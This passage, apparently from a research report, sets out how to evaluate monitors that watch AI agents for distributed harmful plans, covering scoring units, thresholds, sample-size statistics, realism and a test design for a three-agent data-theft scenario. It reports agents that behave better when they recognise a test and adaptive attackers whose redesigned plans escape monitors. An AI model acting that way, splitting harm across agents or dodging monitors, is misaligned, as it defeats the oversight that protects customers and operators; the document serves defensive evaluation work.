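Demirkiran and Ernstberger show that a detector's score can depend heavily on the unit of analysis. On a set of steps derived from the AgentHarm benchmark, a guard model had an F1 score of 0.902 when each step counted equally and 0.719 when each interaction counted equally. Harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7, so the step-level score gave far more weight to the harmful ones. A rule that called every step unsafe would have scored 0.836.

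For a distributed plan, an evaluation should measure recall per campaign, so that flagging five sessions of one campaign counts as one success. It should count false alarms in the unit a reviewer has to open, such as a session. One part of Azarafrooz's benchmark places 109 messages from 26 attack scenarios among about 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain no attack. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of the attack-free sessions would raise about 50 false alarms, nearly twice the number of attacks. If the monitor instead judges whole campaigns, each harmless case needs about as many sessions as a harmful one, because a case with more sessions gives the monitor more chances to raise a flag.

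### Thresholds, onset labels and timing

The evaluator should choose the threshold using separate harmless cases, then keep it fixed. A strict limit on false positives may be impossible to meet. When Pramod and colleagues set the limit at 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless traces had the same high score as the attacks.

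A monitor may also perform very badly because of a software fault. One monitor's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500 when a setting made the model use up its output allowance before giving a score. An easy check is to count the distinct scores, which fell from 303 to 10 in this case.

To judge timing, several raters should mark the message where each plan first becomes harmful, without seeing the monitor's scores or the attacker's stated goal. Copies of one model are not independent raters. Two instances of Claude Opus 5 chose the same message in 37 of 40 traces, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 27. Where raters disagree, the evaluator can calculate the timing results twice, using the earliest label and then the latest.

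Besides window credit, an evaluation can usefully report how many steps remained at the first flag and what harm had already occurred. For the data theft, the simplest useful measure is the share of plans flagged before the email is sent, allowing for the monitor's response time.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor raises no alarms on n independent harmless cases. If its true false-positive rate were F, the probability of this would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, n has to be large enough to make this probability at most 5%:

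n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F).

For a rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 cases. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. After even one false alarm, the test can't show that the monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough, although it might be. A monitor with a true rate of 0.2% would get through 299 cases without a false alarm only 55% of the time.

A larger test can allow a few alarms. With 1,000 cases, four or fewer alarms are enough to show a rate below 1%, and a monitor with a true alarm rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time.

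The same reasoning applies to attacks that a monitor appears to stop completely. After 0 successful attacks in 50, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

Hu and Wang report 7.1% for their 50 attacks because they use a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025. With either a one-sided or a two-sided interval, a monitor that stopped all 50 attacks might still let through one in 20.

Recall is usually not close to 0% or 100%, so estimating it accurately takes many test plans. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful plans, the estimate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way with 50 plans in the test, and by about 5 with 250.

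All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If an evaluator makes 300 harmless cases by writing ten versions of each of 30 scenarios, and the monitor always treats the ten versions alike, the test has only 30 independent cases. Zero alarms would then be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 9.5%.

### Realism

Pramod and colleagues used a model to write the traces of their divided tasks. The model knew the attacker's goal, so its wording might have given the harmful traces away. To test this, the researchers had it rewrite 50 harmful traces without telling it the goal. Their monitor flagged 40 of the rewritten traces and 42 of the originals, so this leak made little difference. The model may have other habits that distinguish harmful traces from harmless ones. Using several models to write the traces reduces this risk, as does running real tools the way DecompBench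 does.

In most tests, evaluators instruct the agents to carry out a plan, because spontaneous plans are rare, as they were in Rose and colleagues' message-board experiment. Instructed plans supply enough cases to measure recall, but a detector can learn to recognize signs of the instruction instead of the plan. Evaluators should therefore report spontaneous cases separately.

Agents instructed to cause harm may drift back to cooperating over a long task, so a trace labeled harmful because of those instructions may contain no harm for a monitor to find. Evaluators should label each trace by what the agents did. Discarding every unclear case is also a problem, because the remaining plans are likely to be the most obvious ones.

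Some agents recognise that they are in a test and behave better, as several newer models did in the Mythos 5 replays. This makes it hard to estimate how often an agent would attack in ordinary use. It matters less when measuring a monitor's recall, because the harmful traces can come from another model or from people. But those traces may differ from the ones a newer model would produce.

Adversaries who know about the monitor make the test harder. In a test by Pramod and colleagues, few attacks escaped when a model could only reword them. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where attackers could choose their actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.6 did not catch 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in any of ten trials. A realistic evaluation should therefore let attackers change what the agents do, give them a fixed number of attempts, and recheck that the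 altered plan still causes harm and still needs every part.

### A specification for the three-agent firm

This design tests whether merging the agents' traces helps a monitor stop the theft of customer data.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Plan | A user knows the whole plan and sends each agent a separate request. Planted instructions form a separate test. |
| Setting | A simulated firm with invented customers and a closed email system. Software outside the agents' control logs every request, permission change, file operation and email. |
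| Harmful cases | 250 thefts from separately written scenarios, in several industries |
| Matched harmless cases | 250 authorised audits, each with the same opening and copying steps as one of the thefts |
| Ordinary cases | 1,000 for setting thresholds and another 1,000 for testing, each covering all three agents' work over a similar period |
| Views | Each agent's trace separately; the merged trace; the merged trace with records of who authorised each request; each trace merged with unrelated work as a control |
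| Check on the parts | Block each step in turn, and discard any scenario in which the data still leaks |
| Shortcut checks | Match length and vocabulary within pairs, hold out whole industries, mix parts from different thefts, and hide one agent's trace at a time |
| Threshold | For each view, flag at most 2 of the 1,000 ordinary cases reserved for this purpose, then keep the threshold fixed |
| Labels | A program checks whether customer data reached an outside mailbox. Two people and one model mark the first harmful commitment without seeing the scores. |
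| Outcomes | Record completed thefts, failed attempts and refusals separately, with and without the monitor |
| Main measure | Share of thefts flagged before the mailing agent sends the file |
| Other measures | Steps remaining at the first flag, false flags on audits, and false flags on ordinary cases |
| Adaptive test | People who know how the monitor works get 20 attempts per scenario to redesign the theft, using scenarios kept out of the main test |
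| Decision rule | Adopt the merged view if it catches at least 10 percentage points more thefts in time than separate traces do, flags no more than 4 of the 1,000 ordinary test cases, and delays no more audits than the firm agreed to accept beforehand |
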